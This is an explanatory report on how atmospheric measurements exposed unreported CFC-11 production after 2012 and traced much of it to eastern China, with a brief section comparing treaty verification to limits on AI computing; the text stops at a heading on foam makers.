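# The unreported CFC-11 production found in 2018, and whether AI computing could be checked the same way

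## What did the ozone treaty ban, and how was compliance checked?

In May 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, had risen by perhaps a quarter since about 2012 (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, 2018). Every country was supposed to have stopped making the gas by 2010, and governments had declared almost no production since 2006. The scientists concluded that the most likely source was new, undeclared production.

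### The gas and the ozone layer

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) whose molecule has one carbon atom, three chlorine atoms and one fluorine atom. Nature makes essentially none of it, so the CFC-11 in today's air was made in factories. Old polar snow has trapped air from before the chemical industry made CFCs, and the oldest samples contain no measurable CFC-11, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), which the ozone treaty's scientific panel produced in response to the 2018 finding.

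Those factories produced an estimated 10 million tonnes of CFC-11 before 2010, according to *CFC-11*, an overview by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office at the UN Environment Programme. Much of it went into aerosol cans, some into the large chillers that cool office buildings, and smaller amounts into asthma inhalers and tobacco processing. The most relevant use for this report is insulating foam, where CFC-11 was the blowing agent, the substance that forms the bubbles in the plastic. In rigid "closed-cell" foam, most of the gas stays inside the bubbles afterwards.

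CFC-11 reacts with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so it lasts for decades and some of it gradually reaches the stratosphere. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that ultraviolet light there breaks CFC molecules apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly because the reaction does not use the chlorine up. Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer lets more of that light through. Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2018 that CFC-11 still supplied a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere.

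Chemists published the first warning about CFCs in 1974. The United States and several European countries then banned CFC-11 as an aerosol propellant, and world emissions fell from about 350 gigagrams a year (a gigagram, Gg, is a thousand tonnes) to under 300. But the use of CFC-11 in foam and refrigeration kept growing, and by 1987, as Chipperfield and colleagues recount, emissions were back at about 350 Gg a year. That year, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the supply of CFCs rather than particular uses.

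### What has to be zero

The schedule in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* covers CFC-11 and four related CFCs. It sets percentage cuts from a baseline for both production and consumption. Developing countries have later dates and a later baseline.

| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Partial cuts | 75% from January 1994 | 50% from January 2005, 85% from January 2007 |
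| Full phase-out | January 1996 | January 2010 |

CFC production in developed countries fell quickly at first. In 1986, two dozen industrialized countries made 908,000 tonnes of CFCs. By 1996, according to the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP (2019), developed countries were making 34,000 tonnes, about half of it CFC-11. This remaining production was legal. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A*, producers in developed countries could keep supplying the "basic domestic needs" of developing ones, in shrinking amounts, until 2010. The parties (the countries that have joined the treaty) can also agree to exempt uses they consider essential, such as inhalers.

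The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* gives the treaty's definition of "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports. This measures new supply in a country, so a foam maker who uses up an old domestic drum of CFC-11 adds nothing to it. The same article excludes CFC-11 that is already inside a manufactured product, so the controls do not cover a refrigerator or an insulation panel full of the gas. Chipperfield and colleagues point out that the treaty also does not cap CFC-11 emissions.

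The *controlled stage* is the step that an agreement counts and limits. For CFC-11, this is production and cross-border trade. The treaty does not limit what happens later (use, storage in products, escape), on the reasoning that if nobody makes more of the gas, the rest will dwindle on its own.

The treaty also gives "production" a special meaning. It subtracts whatever a country destroys by approved methods and whatever is used entirely to make other chemicals. The second deduction, called the feedstock exemption, is justified on the grounds that little or none of a chemical used up in another process reaches the air. However, Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites a new estimate that feedstock losses are about 3.6 percent, not the 0.5 percent once assumed. The exemption matters to CFC-11 mainly because CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride. The treaty controls that chemical too,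 but plants still lawfully produce it as feedstock and as an unavoidable by-product of making other solvents. The ban on CFC-11 therefore never removed its main ingredient from the market.

### One tonne, from the plant to the stratosphere

Plants that make CFC-11 for insulating foam usually react carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, using an antimony catalyst. This produces a mixture of CFC-11 and a related compound, CFC-12, in proportions the operator can adjust. TEAP estimates that well-run plants lose an average of 0.5 percent of the CFC-11 during production, or 5 kilograms per tonne, but thinks an illicit plant with poor controls might lose as much as 10 percent.

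Losses are much larger at the next step, foam blowing. TEAP estimates that for every 1,000 tonnes that escape while factories make closed-cell foam, 3,000 tonnes or more stay in the product. So up to a quarter of our tonne, about 250 kilograms, reaches the air soon after manufacture. (In an aerosol can, nearly all of it would.) The other 750 kilograms or so join the "bank", the CFC-11 that has been produced but has not yet escaped. Most of the bank is in foam in walls, refrigerators and landfills, and a little is in old chillers. Montzka and colleagues use a figure of 1,420 Gg for the world's bank in 2008, about four years of production at the peak rate of the 1980s.

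The bank releases its CFC-11 slowly, and nobody knows the rate well. *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued with the 2018 paper, assumes an earlier leakage rate of 3.5 percent of the bank a year. At that rate, our foam would release about 26 kilograms in its first year and half of its CFC-11 in twenty years. But TEAP notes that published rates for foam are below 1.5 percent a year, while air measurements imply 3 to 4 percent. At 1.5 percent, losing half would take 46 years. The actual release is surely less steady than either rate implies. Foam loses gas faster when somebody demolishes the building or shreds the refrigerator, while most of the CFC-11 in landfills probably never escapes.

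Released CFC-11 eventually reaches the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light destroys about 98 percent of it, mostly between 15 and 30 kilometers up. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate its atmospheric lifetime at 52 years, with a range of 43 to 67. The lifetime is the amount in the air divided by the amount destroyed each year. With a 52-year lifetime, roughly e^(−t/52) of any release remains after t years, so half is left after 36 years. Removing 95 percent takes three lifetimes, or about 130 to 200 years.

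Air measurements detect only one of these stages, release. The treaty limits production, but the gas can then stay in a bank, such as the foam inside walls, for decades. At most a quarter of any secret production shows up in the air in the near term, and the rest leaks out long afterwards. Old foam also goes on leaking lawfully. A bank of 1,420 Gg that loses 3.5 percent a year emits about 50 Gg a year with no new production. Even with perfect compliance, emissions would not have fallen to zero in 2010. They should have declined steadily as the bank emptied, so the check is whether emissions follow that decline.

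### Governments report on themselves

The treaty's formal compliance system relies on figures reported by the parties themselves, not on measurements of the air. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7*, each party must report annually, within nine months of the year's end, the amounts of each controlled substance it dealt with: what it produced, imported, exported, used as feedstock and destroyed. Parties report gross amounts, and the Secretariat says in its reporting instructions that it deducts feedstock and other exempt uses itself. The Secretariat then prepares a report for an Implementation Committee, which considers the parties' compliance. The data annexes of the report covering 2023 and 2024 are taken or derived from the same national figures.

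This arrangement catches a government that admits to exceeding its limit or fails to report. It is much less effective at detecting a plant that is missing from the reports. Article 7 does not provide for outsiders to visit factories, so the accuracy of the figures depends on each government's knowledge of its own chemical industry and its willingness to share it. The treaty binds states rather than the companies that make the gas, and an official who has never heard of a small plant in a distant county will honestly report zero.

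NOAA puts reported world production of CFC-11 at under half a gigagram a year since 2010, down from a peak of about 350. According to the fact sheet, the limits apply only to production for "dispersive" uses, those that let the gas escape, but parties must report production for every use, including feedstock. The reported total for all uses had been negligible since 2007. If a country had been lawfully making CFC-11 as a feedstock and losing some of it to the air, that production should have been reported, but it wasn't.

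### Checking the result instead of the declaration

The problem was exposed by outcome-based verification, which tests compliance by measuring an effect of the controlled activity. The usual method relies on what the parties declare. Here the controlled activity is production and the effect is CFC-11 in the air, which scientists could measure without a list of factories or permission to enter them. They had been sampling CFC-11 at remote sites since the late 1970s, before the treaty existed.

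Atmospheric measurements can reveal undeclared CFC-11 emissions because the gas's concentration is an integrating observable, a measurable quantity in which the contributions from every source add up. Gas that escapes from a plant left out of the national returns still adds to the total. The usual measure is the mole fraction, the number of CFC-11 molecules in a trillion molecules of air (parts per trillion, or ppt), which was about 226 in 2019. CFC-11 lasts for decades, far longer than winds need to spread it around the globe, so a release in one country eventually raises the concentration at the South Pole. The gas has no significant natural source, so nearly all of what is measured comes from human production.

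Inspecting a declared plant yields good information about that plant but none about undeclared ones. The global emissions total covers both, but it can't by itself show which of them the gas came from. It also includes lawful emissions from old foam, so uncertainty about the bank of gas still in that foam can mask a small amount of cheating.

### The counterpart in AI

An agreement to limit AI would also have to choose which stage to control. Proposals would limit the number of AI chips (processors specialized for training and running AI models) that manufacturers make, the number that operators install, or the amount of computing that developers use. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Computing itself is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic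 operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. A limit on chips differs from a limit on computing because the same chip can sit idle or run for years.

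## How did air samples reveal that CFC-11 was being made again?

NOAA tracks CFC-11 at 12 remote sites, from Alert in the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole. About once a week, staff at each site wait for the wind to blow from a clean direction, fill a pair of glass or steel flasks with air, and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The global average in these samples fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. In their 2018 paper, Montzka and colleagues inferred from this slowdown that emissions had risen, and from the rise that someone was producing CFC-11 again.

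The global average never rose, but its decline slowed, which was a surprise because the decline should have been speeding up. As the bank empties and emissions shrink, the concentration should fall faster each year until the rate of decline nears the limit set by the gas's lifetime, about 2 percent a year. Before 2018, scientific assessments had projected that the decline would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002. NOAA puts the expected decline from 2015 to 2017 at 2.5 ppt a year, more than double the decline it measured.

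Part of this gap began before 2013. The decline held steady at 2.1 ppt a year for a decade when it should have been accelerating, which Montzka and colleagues took to mean that scientists did not fully understand the sources of CFC-11 or its removal. Their claim about new production applies to the further change after 2012.

### Measuring a change of 1 ppt

One ppt is less than half a percent of the CFC-11 in the air, so a small drift in the instruments could have produced the slowdown. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded it, which helps to rule out drift. Two are instruments in Boulder that analyse the flasks, and the third is a set of automated instruments that analyse the air at six of the sites several times a day. All are gas chromatographs, which separate the gases in a sample by passing it through a long, narrow column. The field instruments and one of the Boulder instruments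 then use an electron capture detector, which responds strongly to gases containing chlorine. The other Boulder instrument uses a mass spectrometer, which counts molecular fragments of a chosen mass.

However, the laboratory calibrates all three against reference gases it prepares itself, so an error in those gases would affect every result. To check for this, the staff repeatedly measured separate sets of cylinders. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the mass spectrometer's scale stayed consistent to better than 0.1 ppt over 2010–2017, and the electron capture scale to about 0.2 ppt. By mid-2017, the concentration was roughly 4 ppt higher than it would have been if the old decline had continued, far more than drift of that size could explain.

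A separate network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), measures CFC-11 at its own stations. From 2008 to 2012, NOAA's electron capture results fell about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's, but the difference became negligible when NOAA revised its calibration in 2016. AGAGE's data then confirmed the 2018 finding, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. They also cite satellite measurements at altitudes of 5.5 to 10.5 kilometers, where the decline in CFC-11 has slowed to about 0.5 percent a year since 2012.

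### From concentrations to emissions

To turn a concentration into an emission rate, scientists use a mass balance. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, called the burden, grows by what the world emits and shrinks by what sunlight destroys. The amount destroyed each year is the burden divided by the lifetime, so

emissions = change in burden + burden / lifetime

Each term on the right except the lifetime comes from the air samples. Montzka and colleagues based their main estimate on a lifetime of 57.5 years, which is within the accepted range of 43 to 67 years and matches the lifetime in one of the atmospheric models they used for later tests.

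The calculation also requires converting ppt to mass. If CFC-11 were spread evenly through the atmosphere, 1 ppt would weigh about 24 Gg (24,000 tonnes). The stratosphere has less CFC-11 than the air below because sunlight destroys the gas there, so 1 ppt at the surface corresponds to about 23 Gg in the whole atmosphere.

The remaining inputs are the concentrations. The paper gives the 2002–2012 decline as 2.1 ppt a year, or 0.85 percent a year, which implies an average concentration of about 247 ppt. By mid-2016, the average was about 230 ppt. The table shows the calculation for both periods.

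| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (ppt) | 247 | 230 |
| Burden, at 23 Gg per ppt (Gg) | 5,681 | 5,290 |
| Destruction, burden / 57.5 (Gg a year) | 98.8 | 92.0 |
| Change in burden (Gg a year) | −48.3 | −23.0 |
| **Emissions (Gg a year)** | **50.5** | **69.0** |
| Estimate by Montzka and colleagues (Gg a year) | 54 ± 3 | 67 ± 3 (for 2014–2016) |

CFC-11 has a lifetime of 57.5 years, so without new emissions a concentration of 230 ppt would fall by about 4 ppt in a year. In the later period, the measured fall was only 1 ppt a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 3 ppt, or 69 Gg. Emissions can therefore rise substantially while the concentration is still falling.

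This calculation treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Montzka and colleagues used three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. In their model, air takes about 1.1 years to exchange between the hemispheres and about 2 years to exchange between the stratosphere and the air below. They placed 95 percent of CFC-11 emissions in the northern hemisphere and all CFC-11 destruction in the stratosphere.

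The extra boxes matter because air takes time to rise into the stratosphere. While the surface concentration of CFC-11 is falling, stratospheric air dates from when CFC-11 was more plentiful, so slightly more is destroyed than you would expect from the surface concentration. A single-box model leaves out this delay and slightly underestimates emissions, which helps explain why it gives 50.5 Gg a year for the first period instead of 54. The rounded conversion factor accounts for some of the remaining difference.

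In the second period, an opposite error roughly cancels this one. When the surface decline slows, the amount in the stratosphere keeps falling at nearly the old rate for a while, so the whole burden shrinks faster than the surface samples imply. The difference in dates probably matters more here, because the decline of 1.0 ppt a year is for mid-2015 to mid-2017, whereas the paper's 67 Gg is an average for 2014–2016. Rounding also affects the result, since each 0.1 ppt a year changes it by 2.3 Gg. With NOAA's figure for 2015–2017, a decline of 1.1 ppt a year, the one-box result drops from 69 Gg to about 67.

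As a check, Montzka and colleagues also ran a 12-box model, with four bands of latitude and three layers of altitude. It gave almost the same results. For 2014, for example, its estimate was 68.8 Gg, compared with 68.9 Gg from the three-box model. Box models are still used routinely. Western (2025) presents annually updated emissions for 42 gases, calculated from AGAGE measurements with a 12-box model.

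### Why the increase is firmer than the level

In the three-box model, CFC-11 emissions were 13 ± 5 Gg a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012. (This uncertainty and the others quoted here are one standard deviation.) The increase is known much better than total emissions, because an error in CFC-11's assumed lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods in the same direction. Repeating the one-box calculation with the shortest and longest accepted lifetimes shows how much of this error cancels.

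| Assumed lifetime | Emissions, 2002–2012 | Emissions, mid-2015 to mid-2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 83.8 | 100.0 | 16.2 |
| 57.5 years | 50.5 | 69.0 | 18.5 |
| 67 years | 36.5 | 56.0 | 19.5 |

*(All in Gg a year. The one-box increase is larger than the paper's 13 Gg for the reasons above.)*

Emissions in the first period could be anywhere from 36 to 84 Gg, a range of 47 Gg. The increase varies by only about 3 Gg. The algebra shows why. Subtracting one period from the other gives

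increase in emissions = change in the trend + (difference in burden / lifetime)

The lifetime now divides only the difference between the two burdens, about 390 Gg, instead of a burden of more than 5,000 Gg. The trend term, about 25 Gg a year, does not depend on the lifetime. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the lifetime contributes ±1.5 Gg to the error in the increase, close to the value in the table.

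Most of the ±5 Gg uncertainty comes from the measurements. Twelve sites are a small sample of the planet, so the group recalculated the global average many times with randomly chosen sets of sites. The averages varied by 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, enough to shift a single year's emissions by 1.5 to 3 Gg. The group also compared results from the three measurement systems and from the 12-box model. All these approaches gave a similar overall uncertainty.

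The percentage increase is less certain than the increase in gigagrams because it depends on the uncertain starting level. The paper's figure of 25 percent assumes a lifetime of 57.5 years. With a lifetime of 52 years, the increase is 21 percent.

The box models leave out the ocean, which absorbs some CFC-11 and so shortens the gas's total lifetime. But *On the effects of the ocean on atmospheric CFC-11 lifetimes and emissions* finds that changes in ocean uptake reduce the unexpected increase by only 0.4 ± 0.3 Gg a year.

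This reasoning assumes that the lifetime of CFC-11, whatever its length, was the same in both periods. If the stratosphere had destroyed CFC-11 more slowly after 2012, the surface decline would have slowed without any extra emissions. Destruction would have had to drop by about a fifth to explain the whole change. Slow mixing between the stratosphere and the air below could have had a similar effect. To distinguish these possibilities from a real increase in emissions, Montzka and colleagues needed evidence that did not depend on the global trend.

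### The north pulled away from the south

Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air contains slightly more of it. The difference grows when emissions rise. It shrank from 1995 as emissions fell, but after 2012 it grew by about 50 percent, by the 2018 paper's estimate. Later figures from Chipperfield and colleagues, 1.8 ppt in 2012 and 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017, imply growth of about 60 percent. The difference had last been that large in the late 1990s, when factories were still lawfully making tens of thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

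Slower mixing between the hemispheres could also have widened the gap. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the exchange time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years to explain the change. Slower mixing would have affected other gases too, so they looked at HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, two refrigerants that also come mainly from the north. For both, the relationship between emissions and the north–south difference was the same before and after 2012, which limits any change in the exchange time to less than 10 percent. Moving the same emissions to different countries would not explain the wider gap either, because as industry shifted away from Europe and the United States, emissions probably moved closer to the equator, which would have narrowed it.

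The north–south gap shows more reliably that emissions rose than by how much. Over 1978–2016, each extra gigagram of annual emissions was associated with a gap 0.036 ppt wider. At that rate, a 13 Gg rise in annual emissions would widen the gap by about 0.5 ppt, only about half the widening observed. In detailed atmospheric models, the simulated gap grew by more or less than the real one, depending on where the modellers placed the emissions and which winds they used. But it did not grow in any simulation that held emissions constant after 2012.

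### Polluted air over Hawaii

NOAA's station on Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, is 3,400 meters above sea level and surrounded by ocean, but pollution from Asia reaches it in autumn, when little air is descending from the stratosphere. The polluted air contains more HCFC-22, dichloromethane (a solvent) and carbon monoxide than the cleaner air around it. Industry in eastern Asia releases large amounts of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, so their levels tend to rise and fall together in the station's weekly flask samples, as they had every autumn since 2009.

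CFC-11 did not follow this pattern at first. In 2010, a flask with a lot of HCFC-22 was no more likely than any other to contain extra CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues found that after 2012, CFC-11 was strongly correlated with HCFC-22 and dichloromethane. The air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia now carried extra CFC-11, which it had not done before.

To check where the air came from, the group ran a weather model backwards for 30 days from the time of each sample. In both 2011 and 2016, the flasks with a lot of HCFC-22 contained air that had passed near the ground in eastern Asia, but only the 2016 flasks also had extra CFC-11. Winds carried Asian air to Hawaii in both years, so the extra CFC-11 came from a change in what that air contained.

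I doubt a change in the stratosphere explains this, because it would affect background CFC-11 levels everywhere, and there is no obvious reason its effect would rise and fall with levels of industrial solvents from week to week.

The Hawaii measurements are much easier to explain if someone in eastern Asia had started releasing CFC-11. Hawaii is too far away for the measurements to show where in the region the CFC-11 came from, and Montzka and colleagues did not name a country.

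### Could the winds account for it?

Stratospheric circulation remained the most serious alternative explanation because it did change in those years. A strong El Niño in late 2015 and early 2016 disturbed the tropics, and the regular alternation of winds in the tropical stratosphere broke down at about the same time. Box models cannot represent such events because they use the same pattern of air movement every year.

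Montzka and colleagues therefore turned to two three-dimensional models of atmospheric chemistry and climate, and ran them with reconstructions of the actual weather. They first used the emissions from the three-box model. The simulated decline in CFC-11 matched the measurements up to 2012 but was slower than measured after that, which suggested that the box model had put emissions too high. When they reran the later years repeating the 2012 winds each year, most of the mismatch disappeared, so the real winds had evidently contributed to the slowdown.

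They then kept the real winds but held emissions at their 2012 level. This time the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one, so the winds could not explain the whole slowdown. The group concluded that emissions might have increased by as little as half the box model's estimate of 13 Gg a year, or about 6 or 7 Gg a year. They gave no more exact correction because the result varied with the model and the weather reconstruction.

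Other long-lived gases provide a further check because they pass through the same stratosphere. Several of them also declined more slowly or grew faster in 2015, which fits a shared cause. But the change in CFC-11 was larger, and it continued in 2016, when the other gases changed little further or had begun to return to normal.

Later work has weakened the circulation argument. Chipperfield and colleagues report an analysis that combined the data from both networks and used three-dimensional models to correct each year's emissions for the winds. It gives 56 ± 5 Gg a year for 2008–2012 and 69 ± 6 for 2014–2017, an increase of 13 ± 7. They now consider it unlikely that the winds produced half of the original estimate. But the uncertainty is wider, and the increase is slightly less than two standard deviations from zero, so the north–south gap and the Hawaiian samples are an important part of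 the case.

### Could it have come from old foam?

If emissions did rise, the extra gas might still have been old, lawfully made CFC-11 leaking from the bank faster than before. Montzka and colleagues' yearly estimates show how much faster the bank would have had to leak to explain the rise.

| Year | Emissions, three-box model (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54.4 | 31.8 |
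| 2005 | 54.4 | 13.9 |
| 2008 | 54.9 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 51.1 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 50.9 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 64.8 | no figure |
| 2016 | 68.0 | no figure |

If the reported production were correct, the bank's leakage rate would have had to nearly double between 2008 and 2016, which NOAA considers very unlikely. The bank held about 1,420 Gg in 2008, and that year's emissions were 3.9 percent of it. From 2008 to the end of 2015, the world emitted about 460 Gg and reported making about 3 Gg, which would leave about 960 Gg in the bank. Emissions of 68 Gg in 2016 would then be 7 percent of what was left.

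The doubling of the leakage rate depends on the size of the bank, which is uncertain. Chipperfield and colleagues cite a range of 900 to 2,300 Gg for 2018, and at the top of that range, 68 Gg would be an unremarkable 3 percent. But a larger bank doesn't explain why emissions rose by about a third between 2012 and 2014. There is no reason for foam installed in millions of buildings and refrigerators over several decades to start leaking faster all at once. Changing the assumed lifetime of CFC-11 doesn't make leakage a better explanation either. Montzka and colleagues tried values from 43 to 67 years, and the leakage rate roughly doubled over a decade in every case.

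Demolition is a more plausible way for the bank to release gas quickly, but experts expected it to add only a small and slowly growing amount because buildings come down gradually. Emissions from demolition should also have risen first in the developed countries that used most of the world's CFC-11 in the 1970s. In the United States, emissions fell between 2008 and 2014, and a rougher analysis of later measurements found no substantial increase. Demolition in eastern Asia would fit the Hawaiian samples better, but it would have had to begin suddenly, on a very large scale, in about 2013.

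NOAA rejects another possible explanation, that someone found a use for old CFC-11 still in drums or tanks, because nearly all the old CFC-11 that hasn't yet escaped into the air is trapped in foam. The accessible stockpiles are thought to be too small to supply an extra 13 Gg a year for several years.

The remaining possibility was accidental production. Plants that make HCFC-22 and similar chemicals react chlorinated methanes with hydrogen fluoride, which can create some CFC-11 as a by-product. Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be fairly small, and thought that operators would capture most of the gas and recycle or destroy it. This is the least tested step in their argument, because they relied on their knowledge of the industry and had no measurements from the plants. But even if the CFC-11 was a by-product, the official figures were still wrong, because the treaty requires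 countries to report unintentional production too, and the reported total was close to zero.

### New production by elimination

Montzka and colleagues found each of these explanations unlikely or too small, and concluded that the evidence "suggests" the extra gas came from new production that nobody had reported to the Ozone Secretariat. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who was not involved in the study, described it more bluntly to the Associated Press (2018) as "rogue production".

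The rise in emissions is well supported, because the global trend, the north–south gap and the Hawaiian samples all changed at about the same time, and an increase in emissions explains all three. The conclusion that the gas was newly made is less certain, because it depends on an inference about the foam bank, which nobody can measure directly. That inference is based mainly on how abruptly emissions rose. A slower increase of the same size would have been much easier to attribute to ageing foam or demolition.

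The method was also slow. To calculate emissions for one calendar year, the group needed measurements up to the middle of the next. Each year's estimate was uncertain by 2 to 6 Gg, and winds added further variation, so one high year would have been weak evidence of an increase. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but Montzka and colleagues did not submit their paper until November 2017, after three consecutive years at the higher level.

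## How was the source traced to eastern China?

A year after NOAA's samples revealed the extra CFC-11, measurements from two islands downwind of China showed that much of it was coming from eastern China. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the northeastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

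Remote stations could not have produced this result, because winds mix the air thoroughly before it reaches them. An extra 7 Gg a year raises the world average by about 0.3 ppt over a year, whether the gas escapes in Shandong or in Spain. Even measurements of polluted air over Hawaii had narrowed the search only to eastern Asia.

The same emissions are much easier to detect near the source. Shandong and Hebei cover roughly 350,000 square kilometers, so 7 Gg a year spread evenly over them is 20 kilograms per square kilometer. Air moving at 5 meters a second takes about 33 hours to cross 600 kilometers of this area and gains about 75 grams of CFC-11 per square kilometer on the way. If the gas mixes through the lowest kilometer of the atmosphere, its concentration rises by about 13 ppt. The plume thins out as it crosses the sea, but a rise of even a few ppt in one day is large compared with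 0.3 ppt in a year.

### Two islands downwind

The stations are at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Gosan belongs to the AGAGE network, and Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs Hateruma. Both measure CFC-11 often enough to record a plume as it passes, whereas weekly flask samples would miss most plumes. NOAA also waits for clean wind before sampling, so it avoids the air that would show where a nearby source is.

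Rigby and his co-authors described the search in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. After the 2018 paper, they looked through records from monitoring stations around the world. Most of the stations near industrial regions are in North America and Europe, and their data fitted the expected slow decline. But at Gosan and Hateruma, the spikes in CFC-11 had become larger since 2013.

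Larger spikes suggest larger emissions nearby, but a run of winters with more wind from the Chinese mainland would also produce more and larger spikes, even if emissions hadn't risen. The group therefore had to work out where the air in each measurement had been.

### Working back from the wind

Scientists first separate the plume from the background, because most of the CFC-11 in any sample does not come from recent local emissions. If clean ocean air contains 231 ppt and a reading is 244 ppt, only the extra 13 ppt came from upwind in the past few days. Scientists estimate the background from the low, steady readings between plumes and from measurements at remote sites. If their estimate is 1 ppt too low, every plume appears 1 ppt larger than it is.

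The next step is to simulate how the air reached the station. One common way is to release a large number of imaginary particles at the station in a computer model, then run the recorded weather backwards. The more particles pass close to the ground in a place, the more its emissions affect the station's reading. A map of this sensitivity at a given hour is often called the station's footprint. *New CFC-11 emissions identified from China* (Rigby, 2019) includes an example for both stations on a day in December 2014. Winter is a good time to detect Chinese emissions because the prevailing winds in this part of Asia then blow from the continent out to sea.

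The footprints show how much each region would add to a reading for each gigagram it emits per year. Inverse modelling then finds the emissions that best explain the readings. With only two regions, A and B, the relationship is

excess over background = (sensitivity to A × emissions from A) + (sensitivity to B × emissions from B) + error

Suppose a station records these two plumes:

| | Sensitivity to A (ppt per Gg a year) | Sensitivity to B (ppt per Gg a year) | Excess (ppt) |
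|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Thursday | 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 |

If there is no error, the only solution is that A emits 7 Gg a year and B emits 2. This method works only if the wind changes between measurements. If Thursday's air had followed Monday's route at half the speed, the sensitivities would have been 4 and 1 and the excess 30 ppt. Thursday's equation would then have been Monday's doubled, which adds no information. Emissions of 7 and 2 would still fit, but so would 5 and 10. This is why neighbouring areas along the same wind path are hard to tell apart, however many plumes the station records.

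A real inversion uses a very large number of readings and divides the map into many areas, and no set of emissions fits every reading exactly. Many methods therefore begin with a starting estimate for each area, based on older data, and choose the emissions that minimize

Σ [(measured − simulated) / error]² + Σ [(emissions − starting estimate) / uncertainty of that estimate]²

The first sum penalizes emissions that fit the readings badly, and the second penalizes emissions far from the starting estimate. When wind often carries air from an area to a station, the readings largely determine the result for that area. But if air from an area seldom reaches a station, the method returns the starting estimate, so a map of the results can show a figure for a place that nobody has measured.

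### How firm is the 7 gigagrams?

Four research groups analysed the Gosan and Hateruma data, each with its own modelling method. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), all four found the largest changes in Shandong and Hebei. The researchers said they could not reliably locate sources more precisely than by province because of weather patterns and the small number of stations.

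The region's total emissions reached about 13,400 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Subtracting the increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year leaves about 6,400 for 2008–2012, so emissions roughly doubled. The earlier emissions could have leaked lawfully from old foam.

The published uncertainty of 3 Gg is one standard deviation, so the increase is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. If the errors are normally distributed and there was no real increase, the chance of an error large enough to produce this result is about 1 percent. The size of the increase is much less certain, with a two-standard-deviation range of 1 to 13 Gg a year.

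As with the global estimate, an error that is the same in both periods, such as a background set too low throughout, mostly cancels when the increase is calculated, but a proportional error doesn't. If the weather models made plumes 20 percent too dilute, the calculated emissions would be 25 percent too high in both periods, and so would the increase. The finding that emissions doubled would still hold, because the same factor applies to both totals.

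Chinese scientists challenged the estimate. Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, told Caixin that it could be off by nearly 50 percent and that there were far too few stations. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, said that inversion results were uncertain and difficult to verify. Yao's figure does little to rebut the paper, because the paper's own uncertainty is 43 percent of its estimate. Rigby replied that the measured concentrations would be very difficult to explain if the rise were smaller than the paper's range.

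Yao's point about the stations is stronger. All four groups used readings from the same two islands, so their agreement is not evidence that two stations were enough. All four would have missed a source whose emissions never reached either island. Their agreement is still good evidence that the result does not depend on one group's weather model or statistics.

Rigby and colleagues attribute "at least 40 to 60 per cent" of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, where emissions increased by 7 ± 3 Gg a year. An increase of 7 Gg would match those percentages if the global rise was between about 12 and 17.5 Gg a year. The 40 to 60 percent range does not seem to include the full uncertainty in the regional figure. If the global rise was 13 Gg a year, eastern China's share could be from 31 to 77 percent.

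Some experts suggested to Caixin that the gas could have come from old buildings or from imported scrap refrigerators dismantled in China. Rigby thought demolition might have contributed to the rise but that it could not explain all of it, because eastern China alone had shown a larger increase in four or five years than experts had predicted for the whole world over about 20.

### What foam makers said

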